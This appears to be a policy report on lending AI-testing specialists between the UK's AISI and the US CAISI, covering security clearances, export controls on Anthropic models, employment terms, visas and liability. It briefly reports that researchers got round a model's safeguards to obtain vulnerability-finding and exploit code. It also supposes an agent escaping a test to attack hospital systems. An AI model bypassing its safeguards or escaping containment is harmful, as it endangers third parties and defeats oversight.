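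The biggest practical restriction may be on unclassified files. Sponsors must take reasonable steps to keep foreign visitors and guests from accessing "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive material that isn't secret), as well as unpublished data, source code and software. CAISI would have plenty of all these, even without counting material that belongs to AI companies. The owner of the information can authorise access in writing, so CAISI should list the files and code a secondee will need and get those permissions before the loan begins. Otherwise the secondee might have only published papers to work with for the first few weeks.

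The sponsor must be a US citizen who works for the department, and can normally be responsible for no more than five guests. These rules shouldn't delay a single secondment, but a small centre would need several of its own staff to act as sponsors for a whole British team.

An American seconded to AISI would start with the baseline check. Some government sites also require a Counter-Terrorist Check for unescorted entry, and that check could take longer because the secondee has not lived in the UK for long. AISI's department could avoid some of the delay by giving the secondee a desk and computer in an area where the baseline check is enough.

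### Secrecy during and after the loan

A British secondee must sign a nondisclosure agreement before seeing American secrets, and American criminal law on leaks applies to foreigners as well as citizens. The secondee also remains bound by British law. Under section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, a current or former civil servant commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure of confidential information from another country. The maximum penalty under the Act for an unauthorised disclosure is two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both, according to a summary of a government letter in Beyond the Vote's *Response from the Cabinet Office* (2026).

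The Official Secrets Act 1989 probably also covers an American at AISI. It applies to civil servants and "government contractors", a term broad enough to include someone who provides services for a minister's department. AISI would still be wise to have the secondee sign a written undertaking, to avoid a later dispute over the definition. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt with spying.

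These duties limit what a secondee can bring home. Britain can use another country's classified information only for the purpose it was shared for, unless the originator agrees to another use. British officials also need permission to publish unclassified information from a partner or pass it to a third country. An evaluator back from six months at CAISI could teach AISI colleagues a better way to spot a broken test, but would have to ask the Americans before using an example from a classified project.

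## Could a borrowed expert work on unreleased AI models?

A British expert on loan to CAISI could test an unreleased American model only if its developer agreed and the US government didn't object. The government objected to foreign access twice in 2026. In June it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and in September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Both restrictions ended within weeks, but either could have kept a British secondee from a model that CAISI wanted help with.

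### The company's consent

AISI can't force a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026. According to a spokesperson cited there, CAISI's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms.

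Each institute has its own agreements with AI companies, so an evaluator who has tested a company's models in London can't assume that the permission also applies at CAISI. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises "designated government partners" in the US early access to the company's most capable models and their safeguards. It also promises that Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's evaluators. It doesn't specify whether those evaluators could include someone on loan from another government, so CAISI would have to ask Anthropic.

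Anthropic might well let a borrowed expert work on its unreleased models, since it has often let AISI test earlier ones before release. But testers learn how to get round a model's safeguards, and a company may prefer that few people know this.

CAISI's staff have their own reason to get the company's consent. The US Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders lose their jobs and can face a fine and up to a year in prison. The design of an unreleased model or a method of defeating its safeguards could be a trade secret, and the Act has no general exception for allied governments. A CAISI scientist would therefore be wise to get the company's written permission before showing such material to a British colleague. The Commerce Department's rules on foreign guests also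 call for this.

The Act applies mainly to US government officers and employees, so it may not bind a secondee who is still a British civil servant. A company would probably also want the secondee to sign a confidentiality agreement.

The company's consent may no longer be enough for a borrowed expert to work on an unreleased model. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that gives selected partners early access to their models. Partners now need US government approval to join, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which cites a CNBC report. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

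### When showing something counts as exporting it

US export law can apply even if nothing leaves the country. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, someone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the US has exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". If an engineer would need a licence to send a technical document to London, they may also need one to show it to a British colleague in Washington.

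US permanent residents don't count as foreigners under these rules, so a British secondee with a green card would be exempt. For everyone else, the home country is the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian evaluator at AISI who had gained permanent residency in Britain would probably count as British under these rules, although NIST would still treat them as Indian when deciding whether to admit them.

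It is much less clear whether using an AI model counts as receiving technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't. Someone who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The regulations also exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

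Commerce could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the department used to take the narrower view that remote use of software was not an export, as it did in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress has also been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it.

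On the narrower view, a secondee could send prompts to an unreleased model without a licence but might need one to handle its weights. If a company explained in detail how its safeguards worked so that CAISI could attack them, that explanation might also be controlled technology, even if the prompts weren't.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems.

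On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic employees.

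The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm, Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several older models could do the same, and that a narrow flaw didn't justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

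The order ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models. This included the requirement for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

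Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad. So allies didn't immediately regain the version with fewer safeguards when the legal ban ended, though that version would be more useful for testing what the model could do.

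The order's legal basis was doubtful. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to all foreigners worldwide, which Mayer Brown describes as unprecedented. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because Commerce lifted the controls a week later, the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

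These doubts wouldn't have helped a secondee much. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, and few companies would risk criminal penalties to let a visitor keep testing.

### Were allied officials exempt?

The British government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. This was a single anonymous source, but the order's wording also suggested an exemption was unlikely, because it covered every foreign person. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban applied even to cyber defenders from partner countries.

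AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, as had the US government, but it still lost access afterwards along with everyone else.

The partial exemption of 26 June matters more for loans. It let British citizens employed by approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while British organisations still had to wait. US officials were evidently more comfortable with foreigners working in American organisations they trusted than with foreign organisations. That should favour secondees, but the exemption was for "foreign national employees", and a secondee is still employed by the British government. A Briton who had resigned from AISI to join an approved organisation might therefore have had access while one on loan to the same organisation did not.

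It isn't clear whether CAISI was on the approved list. But its researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the dispute and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. A British specialist in defeating safeguards could have helped with this work, but the order would have barred Anthropic from giving that specialist access unless Commerce granted a licence.

### The request of September 2026

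The next dispute began with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. American organisations got to test it before the launch, but AISI didn't. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from its pre-release testing. Anthropic said the model was available only to some US organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

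British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to the same report. Publicly, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

On 24 September Politico reported the White House's request to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

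A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and, in the official's words, "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument makes some sense. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, the US government has reason to fix its own systems before more people can use the model. But AISI would be looking for the same dangers and might find something the Americans had missed. The policy also seems not to have applied to every new model, since AISI and the US government were both testing Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch.

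Unlike the June order, this was a request, and nobody reported any threat of penalties. Stan reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic had a strong incentive to comply because it had lost two products for more than two weeks in June.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Representatives of Trump and two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the Telegraph report, according to The Straits Times. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November, also treat access as restored.

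They put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI waited longer for Mythos 5.1, almost six weeks from its launch if the reversal covered that model.

### What a secondee in Washington could still do

The models CAISI would most want help with are also the ones most likely to be closed to foreigners. Suppose a company gives CAISI an unreleased model that is unusually good at breaking into networks, and CAISI asks AISI for its best cyber evaluator. The abilities that prompted the request also give US officials a reason to keep foreigners away from the model. Even with a sponsor, a badge and a valid clearance, the evaluator could be excluded from the test.

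A secondee without access to a restricted model could still build the test and find its faults using public models such as Kimi K3, and American colleagues could then run it on the restricted one. This would work well for setting token limits or repairing a broken simulated network, but less well for judging odd behaviour, because the secondee would need to read the restricted model's output. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised a theory, mentioned in Harvard Law Review, that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology. A cautious lawyer might therefore withhold the transcripts from the secondee too.

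CAISI would also have to check whether its internal tools automatically send requests to a restricted model, because a foreigner using such a tool might gain access to the model without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies about this problem, which could easily arise at a testing institute whose tools use several models.

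Sending an American to London wouldn't solve the problem. The June order covered exports to any destination, so an American secondee couldn't have given AISI's team access to the models. In September, an American at AISI would also have been working for an institute that didn't have the models.

CAISI could reduce the risk by settling three points in writing before a British secondee travels:

- The company agrees to let this particular person test its unreleased models.
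- Commerce confirms whether the planned access needs an export licence.
- Commerce agrees that any exemption for an organisation's foreign employees also covers people on loan to it.

Officials could still change their minds. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. If such a guarantee named secondees, it would be more useful than the 2024 memorandum, which prevented neither dispute. But if it was also non-binding, the White House could set it aside just as easily.

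### Would a secondee have kept the UK informed?

A British evaluator already working at CAISI might have given AISI a way around these restrictions. The September request was reportedly about sharing models with AISI. Nobody reported that it covered foreigners working inside American agencies, so a secondee might have kept testing Opus 5.5 while colleagues in London waited.

If the request was meant to secure American systems before partners saw the models, officials probably would not have left a partner's employee on the testing team. The secondee would have had even less chance in June, because the order explicitly covered foreigners in the US.

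A secondee who did keep access would have been bound by whatever confidentiality agreement they had signed, and would have needed permission from CAISI, and probably from the company, to tell AISI what they had found. If they had passed on results without permission, the Americans would have had good reason to end the secondment and refuse the next one.

A secondee also couldn't have given much warning of either decision. The June letter came from the Commerce Secretary and took effect at once. According to S&P Global (2026), the department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order, so few people outside Commerce may have known it was coming. CAISI is part of the department, but there is no sign that its evaluators knew in advance. The September request came from the White House.

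A secondee might have been more useful in explaining results that the Americans chose to share. Someone who had watched CAISI test Opus 5.5 could have told AISI, with permission, how long the runs were and which tests had gone wrong. AISI could then have given ministers better advice while it waited for its own access. But American officials would have had to agree to share the results, and in September they wanted to finish their own review first. The Telegraph credits a minister's lobbying with restoring access, and a scientist on loan would have had much less influence over the White House.

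## Who employs, pays and protects the expert during the loan?

The home institute should keep employing and paying the expert while the host directs the daily work. This fits British secondment rules and avoids a problem under the US Constitution, which restricts what American officials can accept from foreign governments. The institutes could agree on most other terms once and reuse them, but some details depend on the expert.

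| Subject | Settle in a standing template | Decide for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Employer and pay | Home body employs and pays | Allowances, family costs |
| Duties and management | Host directs the work, home body appraises it | Job description, named managers |
| Hours, leave and discipline | Whose rules apply | Working pattern, leave already booked |
| Confidentiality and ownership of work | Standard undertakings, rights to use results | Particular models, files or existing research |
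| Recall and return | Notice period, right to come back | The post they return to |
| Visa, tax and social security | Usual routes and who handles the forms | Nationality, residence, length of stay |
| Medical cover and liability | Who insures, who handles claims | Health needs, accompanying family |
| Conflicts of interest | Declaration form, rules on standing aside | Shares, past employers, job offers |

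### The secondment agreement

The Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement* gives British departments one template for sending staff out and another for taking them in. Both are written for exchanges with an ordinary outside employer, so the institutes would have to adapt them. An annex to the US Department of Defense's *US-UK Research and Development Projects (RDP) Memorandum of Understanding*, from 2000, is a closer match because it covers staff whom one defence ministry lends to the other. It doesn't apply to AISI or NIST, but their lawyers could borrow its wording.

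The clause stating who remains the expert's employer can affect eligibility as well as pay. According to the Civil Service guidance, the nationality rules don't apply to an inward secondee who remains employed by an outside body. That removes much of the doubt about whether an American could be seconded to AISI, although the Welsh Government's *Secondment Policy* (2025) applies the rules to inward secondees.

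The job description should list what the secondee will do and name one manager at the host. Under the defence annex, secondees perform only the duties in their job description and can't also represent their own government. The host also can't put them in politically sensitive posts where they might embarrass the government that sent them. This could matter at CAISI. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). AISI might want the right to withdraw a secondee whose manager starts taking instructions from that office.

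The British template's clause on working hours needs some adjustment. It requires the host to follow the Working Time Regulations, which limit the average week to 48 hours unless the worker opts out, and NIST is unlikely to promise to follow British regulations in Washington. Under the defence annex, the two sides choose hours that suit both countries' customs, and the secondee can observe either country's public holidays. The secondee keeps their leave entitlement from home, but the host approves the dates.

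The home institute normally handles discipline and appraisal too. The annex bars the host from disciplining a secondee and the secondee from disciplining the host's staff. If something goes badly wrong, the host's main remedy is to end the loan. A manager in London would find it harder to appraise work that only CAISI had seen, so the agreement should require CAISI to send regular comments on the secondee's work.

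The institutes have to choose between two approaches to confidentiality. The British templates prevent the home body from requiring the secondee to reveal the host's confidential information, while the defence annex has the secondee treat project information as given in confidence by the host to the secondee's government. The defence version suits the institutes better, since they would partly be lending staff to learn from each other, but CAISI would have to accept that AISI could receive what AISI's evaluator learned. Neither version would override a company's own confidentiality agreement.

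Under the inward template, the secondee and their employer also agree that the department may release the secondee's name, employer and type of work if the public or Parliament asks. An American lent for sensitive work might want AISI to change that clause.

The template's terms on who owns a secondee's work need redrafting. They give the host everything a British civil servant creates on secondment, but let an incoming secondee own the rights personally, with a permanent licence for the department. Personal ownership would be odd for an American official, because the US government normally owns inventions its employees make at work. Another UK–US defence agreement, in the US Department of State's *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 09-312* (2009), lets both governments use what their employees produce, free of charge, for defence purposes. The AI institutes could agree the same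 for testing AI models, so that an evaluator could build a tool in Washington and reuse it in London.

Either side can end the loan early under the British templates, which suggest a month's notice. The home department can ask for the person back if it has an urgent need. Both institutes might urgently need the same cyber evaluator after a serious AI incident, so they should decide beforehand whose need comes first.

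A British secondee isn't guaranteed their old job back. Civil Service guidance commits the department to taking them back at the same grade and, where possible, in the same location, but the department may declare them surplus if it has no post. The Welsh Government normally holds the job open for at least 12 months, which would cover a six-month secondment. An American lent under the 1961 foreign aid law keeps their seniority and other rights as a federal employee.

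### Whether an institute can order someone to go

Under the standard British terms, AISI couldn't order an evaluator to work in Washington. The secondee signs the agreement alongside the two organisations, and the Welsh Government describes an outward secondment as voluntary. Some civil servants' contracts require them to move between civil service posts, but a job at a foreign agency isn't a UK civil service post.

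An American agency has more control. It can generally detail staff to other duties without their consent and can dismiss someone who refuses a reassignment. In practice, a foreign posting needs the employee's cooperation, because the employee has to apply for a visa and sign the host's undertakings. An evaluator who didn't want to be in London would probably do the job badly. The US Air Force's *Engineer and Scientist Exchange Program* picks from people who apply, and they must accept the country it offers them.

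Managers have to consent as well. Even for loans between British departments, the foreign ministry withdraws its offer if the home department doesn't confirm in writing that it will release the person (FCDO, 2023). An American coming to AISI may need approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, on top of any from the Civil Service Commission, according to the Civil Service's *GovXchange programme*.

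Some of AISI's best people might not qualify to go. The Civil Service guidance limits outward secondments to staff who:

- got their jobs through fair and open competition
- have passed probation
- have no visa restriction that ties them to a particular workplace.

AISI has hired some specialists under exemptions from open competition, and it sponsors visas for foreign recruits. Read literally, these rules could exclude people in either group. The University of Exeter's *International secondments* also warns that a posting abroad may affect a sponsored worker's permission to stay in the UK. Someone on a fixed-term contract can be seconded only for the time left on it. The guidance dates from 2020 or earlier, so AISI should check whether its department still applies these limits, and to whom.

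Secondments are hard to arrange at short notice, even with a willing volunteer. The Welsh Government allows at least four weeks to arrange one and delays the start if anyone hasn't signed. Jobsgopublic's *Propulsion Systems Integration Engineer*, an advert for a British post at the American F-35 fighter office, lists about a month of preparation in Britain. That posting lasts three years. For a six-month secondment, a template signed in advance could shorten the wait.

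### Why the home institute keeps paying

Article I of the US Constitution bars people who hold an "Office of Profit or Trust" under the United States from accepting "any present, Emolument, Office, or Title" from a foreign state unless Congress consents. An emolument is a payment or other benefit from a job. Justice Department lawyers have applied this Emoluments Clause to government employees well below political leaders, so a NIST scientist would be wise to assume it covers them.

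Congress has consented to federal employees accepting some benefits from foreign governments, but not a British salary, because the 1948 law on lending specialists rules out extra pay. Another law lets federal employees accept small gifts and, with their agency's approval, travel entirely outside the US. AISI could therefore pay for an American secondee's train to Edinburgh but couldn't give them a bonus.

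Britain has no matching constitutional rule, but the Welsh Government bars its secondees from accepting pay or benefits from the host. Staying on the home payroll also normally lets a British secondee remain in the same pension scheme, and the Civil Service guidance advises against moving secondees to the host's payroll because of the effect on their pension. In British local government, the home employer usually keeps paying the secondee and bills the host, according to the Local Government Association's *A guide to the law on secondments* (2020).

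American law on defence exchanges is stricter. According to the text on CustomsMobile, each government must pay its own people's salary, travel and living costs, with a few exceptions such as trips that the host orders. In a reciprocal exchange, the two sides must also send people with essentially equal skills. The US Code (2020) bars these exchange staff from holding an official position in the host's government. These rules don't cover NIST, but they would be a simple starting point for the AI institutes.

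Under the 2009 defence agreement, the home government pays for the secondee's move and housing as well as the salary. For projects without shared costs, the host provides the office, computers and any training the job requires. The US Air Force stops paying its civilian scientists the supplement for living in an expensive American city and instead gives them allowances for housing and living costs abroad. It says this roughly balances out for the home organisation, but the scientist's unit doesn't get a replacement.

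### Employment rights abroad

A British evaluator would probably keep the right to claim unfair dismissal while in Washington. The leading case is *Lawson v Serco* (2006), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people who work abroad normally do not have this right. The judges made exceptions for some employees with strong links to Britain, such as those whom a British employer posts abroad to work for its business at home. A civil servant whom AISI sends to CAISI, pays from London and expects back has a similar link.

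An American seconded to London remains a federal employee and would normally take a dispute with NIST through American procedures. State immunity, which protects governments from being sued in each other's courts, would block most other routes. British law generally gives a foreign state immunity from employment claims by that state's own nationals. American courts usually treat a foreign government's employment of its own civil servants as government business and decline to hear the case. Neither rule stops secondees from suing their own government at home.

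A complaint about the host is more complicated, for example if a manager at AISI discriminates against an American secondee. Britain's Equality Act protects "contract workers", whom one organisation employs and supplies to another, but only if the host has a contract for their services. A non-binding letter between governments might not count as such a contract. AISI could avoid this uncertainty by signing a binding agreement for each secondee.

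A British secondee at CAISI would have more trouble bringing a discrimination claim. The American law on discrimination in federal jobs protects employees and applicants, so the secondee might have to argue that CAISI controlled their work closely enough to count as an employer too. But both governments would be relying on Britain being the only employer, for reasons of pay and security clearance. CAISI should promise in the agreement to investigate complaints and protect the secondee from retaliation, whatever their legal status.

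Responsibility for safety is easier to divide. The host controls the building and equipment, and British law requires employers to protect non-employees on their premises. But under the Civil Service guidance, the home department keeps the underlying duty of care, even if it asks the host to carry out some of it. AISI would therefore need to stay in touch with anyone it sent to Washington.

The British templates send any dispute to the English courts, which a US agency is unlikely to accept. The 2009 defence agreement requires the two governments to settle disputes by talking to each other and bars them from taking them to any court.

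### Visas

A British civil servant generally can't travel to the US on official business under the visa waiver that British tourists use. The State Department requires foreign officials on government business to have an A visa, even for a short visit. Most officials below ministerial and ambassadorial rank use the A-2, which usually doesn't require an interview. The A-2 suits an AISI evaluator who goes to Washington for joint work under AISI's direction.

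A secondee who spends six months taking instructions from CAISI fits the A-2 visa less well. The J-1, for exchange visitors, is probably the better choice, because it covers visiting researchers and NIST can sponsor them. Applicants usually need an interview, and the State Department publishes estimated waiting times for each embassy, but these change and don't guarantee a date for the visa. If either government funds the exchange, the visitor may have to spend two years back home before settling in the US or taking an H-1B job there, such as one at an AI company.

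Americans can enter Britain for meetings with an electronic travel authorisation, which they get online. For a secondment, the most suitable route is probably the Government Authorised Exchange visa, which covers research and fellowships under an approved scheme. The Home Office normally decides applications from abroad within three weeks. The visitor has to be additional to the host's normal staff, so AISI couldn't use this route to fill a vacancy. AISI would also need a suitable scheme and a sponsor, which it could arrange before choosing a secondee.

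### Tax, social security and medical care

The UK–US tax treaty generally lets only the paying government tax its employees' salaries. A Briton on AISI's payroll would therefore keep paying British tax while working in Washington, and an American on NIST's payroll would keep paying American tax while working in London. Exceptions apply to people who are citizens of the host country or already lived there for other reasons. A dual national could therefore owe tax to the host country, and NIST or AISI should get advice before that person travels. The treaty also refers to work done for the paying government, so the secondment agreement should explain how the loan serves the home institute.

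Social security is simpler because a UK-US agreement, in force since 1985, lets an employer send someone to the other country for up to five years and keep them in the home country's system. The home authorities issue a certificate as proof for the host country, so the employee doesn't pay contributions twice.

Medical cover is mainly a concern for the person going to America, where the National Health Service does not pay for treatment. AISI would have to buy insurance or have its department pay the bills. J-1 visitors must have insurance that meets federal minimums, including cover for medical evacuation. An American coming to Britain for more than six months normally pays a health surcharge with the visa application and can then use the health service. Shorter stays carry no surcharge, but hospitals can charge for much of their treatment, so NIST should check that the secondee's federal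 health insurance works abroad.

It is unclear who should cover a secondee for injuries at work. The Civil Service guidance makes the home department responsible if the secondee stays in its pension scheme, whereas the Welsh Government expects the host to provide the cover. The Civil Service Pension Scheme's *Outward Secondment* requires the employer to ask the host whether it provides cover. If it doesn't, the secondee must decide whether to go without or buy private insurance. An evaluator shouldn't have to sort this out, and AISI could promise in its template to provide the cover itself.

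### If the secondee causes harm

An evaluator could do more damage than most office workers. For example, an AI agent might escape a badly built test and attack a hospital's computers. The British template for outward secondments makes the host pay for almost any loss that results from the secondee's actions. NIST couldn't sign that clause as it stands, because US agencies generally can't promise unlimited sums that Congress hasn't approved.

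American law offers some protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, and its definition of an employee includes people who work temporarily for an agency without pay. A British secondee at CAISI could fall within that definition. But the Act excludes claims for harm suffered abroad, so a British hospital couldn't use it to sue over damage from a test in Washington. If an American at AISI caused the harm, British victims would probably sue AISI's department, which would have been directing the work.

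For defence staff, the 2009 agreement refers claims to a 1993 UK–US defence treaty, and the two governments split the cost of some claims in proportion to what each contributed to the project. The AI institutes would need their own arrangement for claims, preferably one that also protects the secondee from paying personally for an honest mistake. It would probably have to be binding, which could trigger the longer American approval process for international agreements.

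### Shares and jobs in AI companies

AISI recruits some of its technical staff from AI companies, whose former employees often still own shares in them. The institute's best-documented case is its former chair, the investor Ian Hogarth. When he took the job in June 2023, he had stakes in four companies within its remit, including Anthropic, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). He disposed of three at their value on the day he became chair, so he didn't profit from any later rise in their value. He arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth, Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.

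Selling their shares would be a lot to ask of an evaluator going abroad for six months. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, and the evaluator might lose a great deal of money. It would be easier to keep the evaluator away from tests of that company's models, but this restriction could also rule out tests of other companies' models. The institutes' Kimi K3 assessment compared a Chinese model with American ones, so someone with shares in an American company would have had an interest in the result.

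An American secondee has less freedom to negotiate a future job. A criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, with exceptions such as small holdings of publicly traded shares. It also bars them from matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are discussing a job. A CAISI scientist discussing a job with OpenAI would have to stay off OpenAI tests in London, just as in Washington. A British guest researcher at CAISI may not count as a federal employee under this law, so NIST should write similar limits into the agreement.

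The conflict can also be political. Collin Burns, who lasted only days as CAISI director in April 2026, had worked at Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with the company and reportedly pushed him out for that reason, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that cites The Washington Post. An AISI evaluator who had also worked at Anthropic might be unwelcome in Washington even if they had sold all their shares. AISI should ask CAISI about this before choosing someone.

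British critics have similar worries about influence. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty have all placed staff in AISI's parent department, and that this raised fears that the government was outsourcing AI policy. A NIST scientist would have no company to promote, but their employer has a duty to resist foreign regulation of American technology, so AISI would be wise not to involve them in advice on regulating AI companies.

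*Managing conflicts of interest of EPSRC-seconded staff*, from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, offers a workable rule. It keeps secondees out of funding decisions in their own field but lets them check that the documents are clearly worded. Similarly, an American at AISI could run a test and correct the technical account of it, while British colleagues advised ministers on how to respond to the results.

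The British rules on jobs after government can apply to inward secondees too, so an American who planned to join an AI company after AISI might need to wait or accept limits on the new work. The template also stops the host from trying to recruit the secondee for an agreed period after the loan, but it can't stop an AI company from doing so.

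## How do governments already lend each other specialists?

The US and its allies regularly lend each other defence scientists and firefighters. Defence scientists usually go for a year or two, and firefighters for about a month. Firefighters can leave within a week of a formal request because Congress passed a law for such loans in 1988 and the fire services agree most of the terms in advance. The AI institutes could copy much of that preparation, but they don't have thousands of people with the same training, and some of their work is secret.

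### Defence scientists and engineers

The Engineer and Scientist Exchange Program places American military and civilian scientists in allied defence laboratories, and allied scientists in American ones. According to the US Air Force, the US has memorandums for the program with 16 countries, including the UK.

In 2022 Haley Dozier, a computer scientist at a US Army research centre in Mississippi, won a year's posting to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the British Ministry of Defence. Only five people from the whole Army were selected (Cooksey, 2022). Postings typically last one to two years, according to the U.S. Army's *Engineers, Scientists Participate in International Exchange Program*, but they can be shorter. Leon Plouviez, a British graduate scientist, spent six months at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Afterwards he was still working with his American sponsor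 and planned to publish a paper based on the research, according to Wetsig's *Engineer and Scientist Exchange Program promotes international cooperation*.

The Pentagon can make these loans under Section 311 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which lets the Secretary of Defense sign exchange agreements with friendly governments. The Pentagon needs the State Department's consent only in some cases, such as an exchange with a security ministry that isn't a defence ministry. CAISI can't use this power because, on the American side, it covers only the armed forces and Defense Department civilians. Its parent agency, NIST, would need State Department authorisation for any loan under the 1948 law on technical specialists. A Pentagon AI researcher therefore probably has an easier legal route to London than a CAISI one.

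The US Air Force describes the programme as "reciprocal, but not one-for-one", so an American can go to Britain without waiting for a British scientist to come to the US. Since 2016 the law has also explicitly allowed one-way loans. This flexibility would suit the AI institutes, because a problem with one person's visa or clearance wouldn't delay the other's exchange.

Each government pays its own people, so neither has to find a legal way to reimburse the other. Section 311 sets no citizenship or clearance requirement, but both governments must accept each person, so the host can still refuse someone on security grounds.

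Most of the evidence that the exchanges work comes from the armed services' own articles about individual scientists. The U.S. Army's *Overseas opportunities* quotes the American pitch to foreign partners: "We have funding and state-of-the-art facilities. But we want your ideas." The argument is that allies with less money have to think more creatively. Britain's AISI has more money than its US counterpart, CAISI, so AISI might learn from how CAISI copes with less.

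Two other American schemes place civilian officials in foreign governments. The Mansfield Fellowships send federal employees to Japanese government offices, and the State Department exchanges diplomats with European foreign ministries. Both are mainly meant to help governments understand each other, so they are a weaker guide to borrowing a technical specialist for an urgent job.

### The law on borrowing firefighters

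Congress passed the Emergency Wildfire Suppression Act in September 1988. Its powers were due to expire at the end of that year, but Congress repealed the expiry date the following April. The law is now in sections 1856m to 1856o of Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

The US Secretaries of Agriculture and the Interior, whose departments manage most federal firefighting, can each make a mutual aid agreement with any "foreign fire organization". They must consult the Secretary of State but don't need the State Department's approval. Each agreement must let either side leave after reasonable notice and must waive claims between the parties for loss, injury or death. It can also provide for one side to repay the other's costs.

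Either Secretary can also send or accept emergency help without an agreement, if they decide it is in the best interest of the United States. According to *International Support in Wildland Fire Suppression*, an archived US government page, this power was the legal basis for help from Australia and New Zealand. The US then signed an agreement with Australia in September 2001, covering three states.

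This emergency power would be particularly useful to CAISI. The law allows the government to accept Australian firefighters when fire officials need them urgently, but a CAISI official who needs a British evaluator has to fit them into NIST's guest researcher rules or find a way round the ban on voluntary services.

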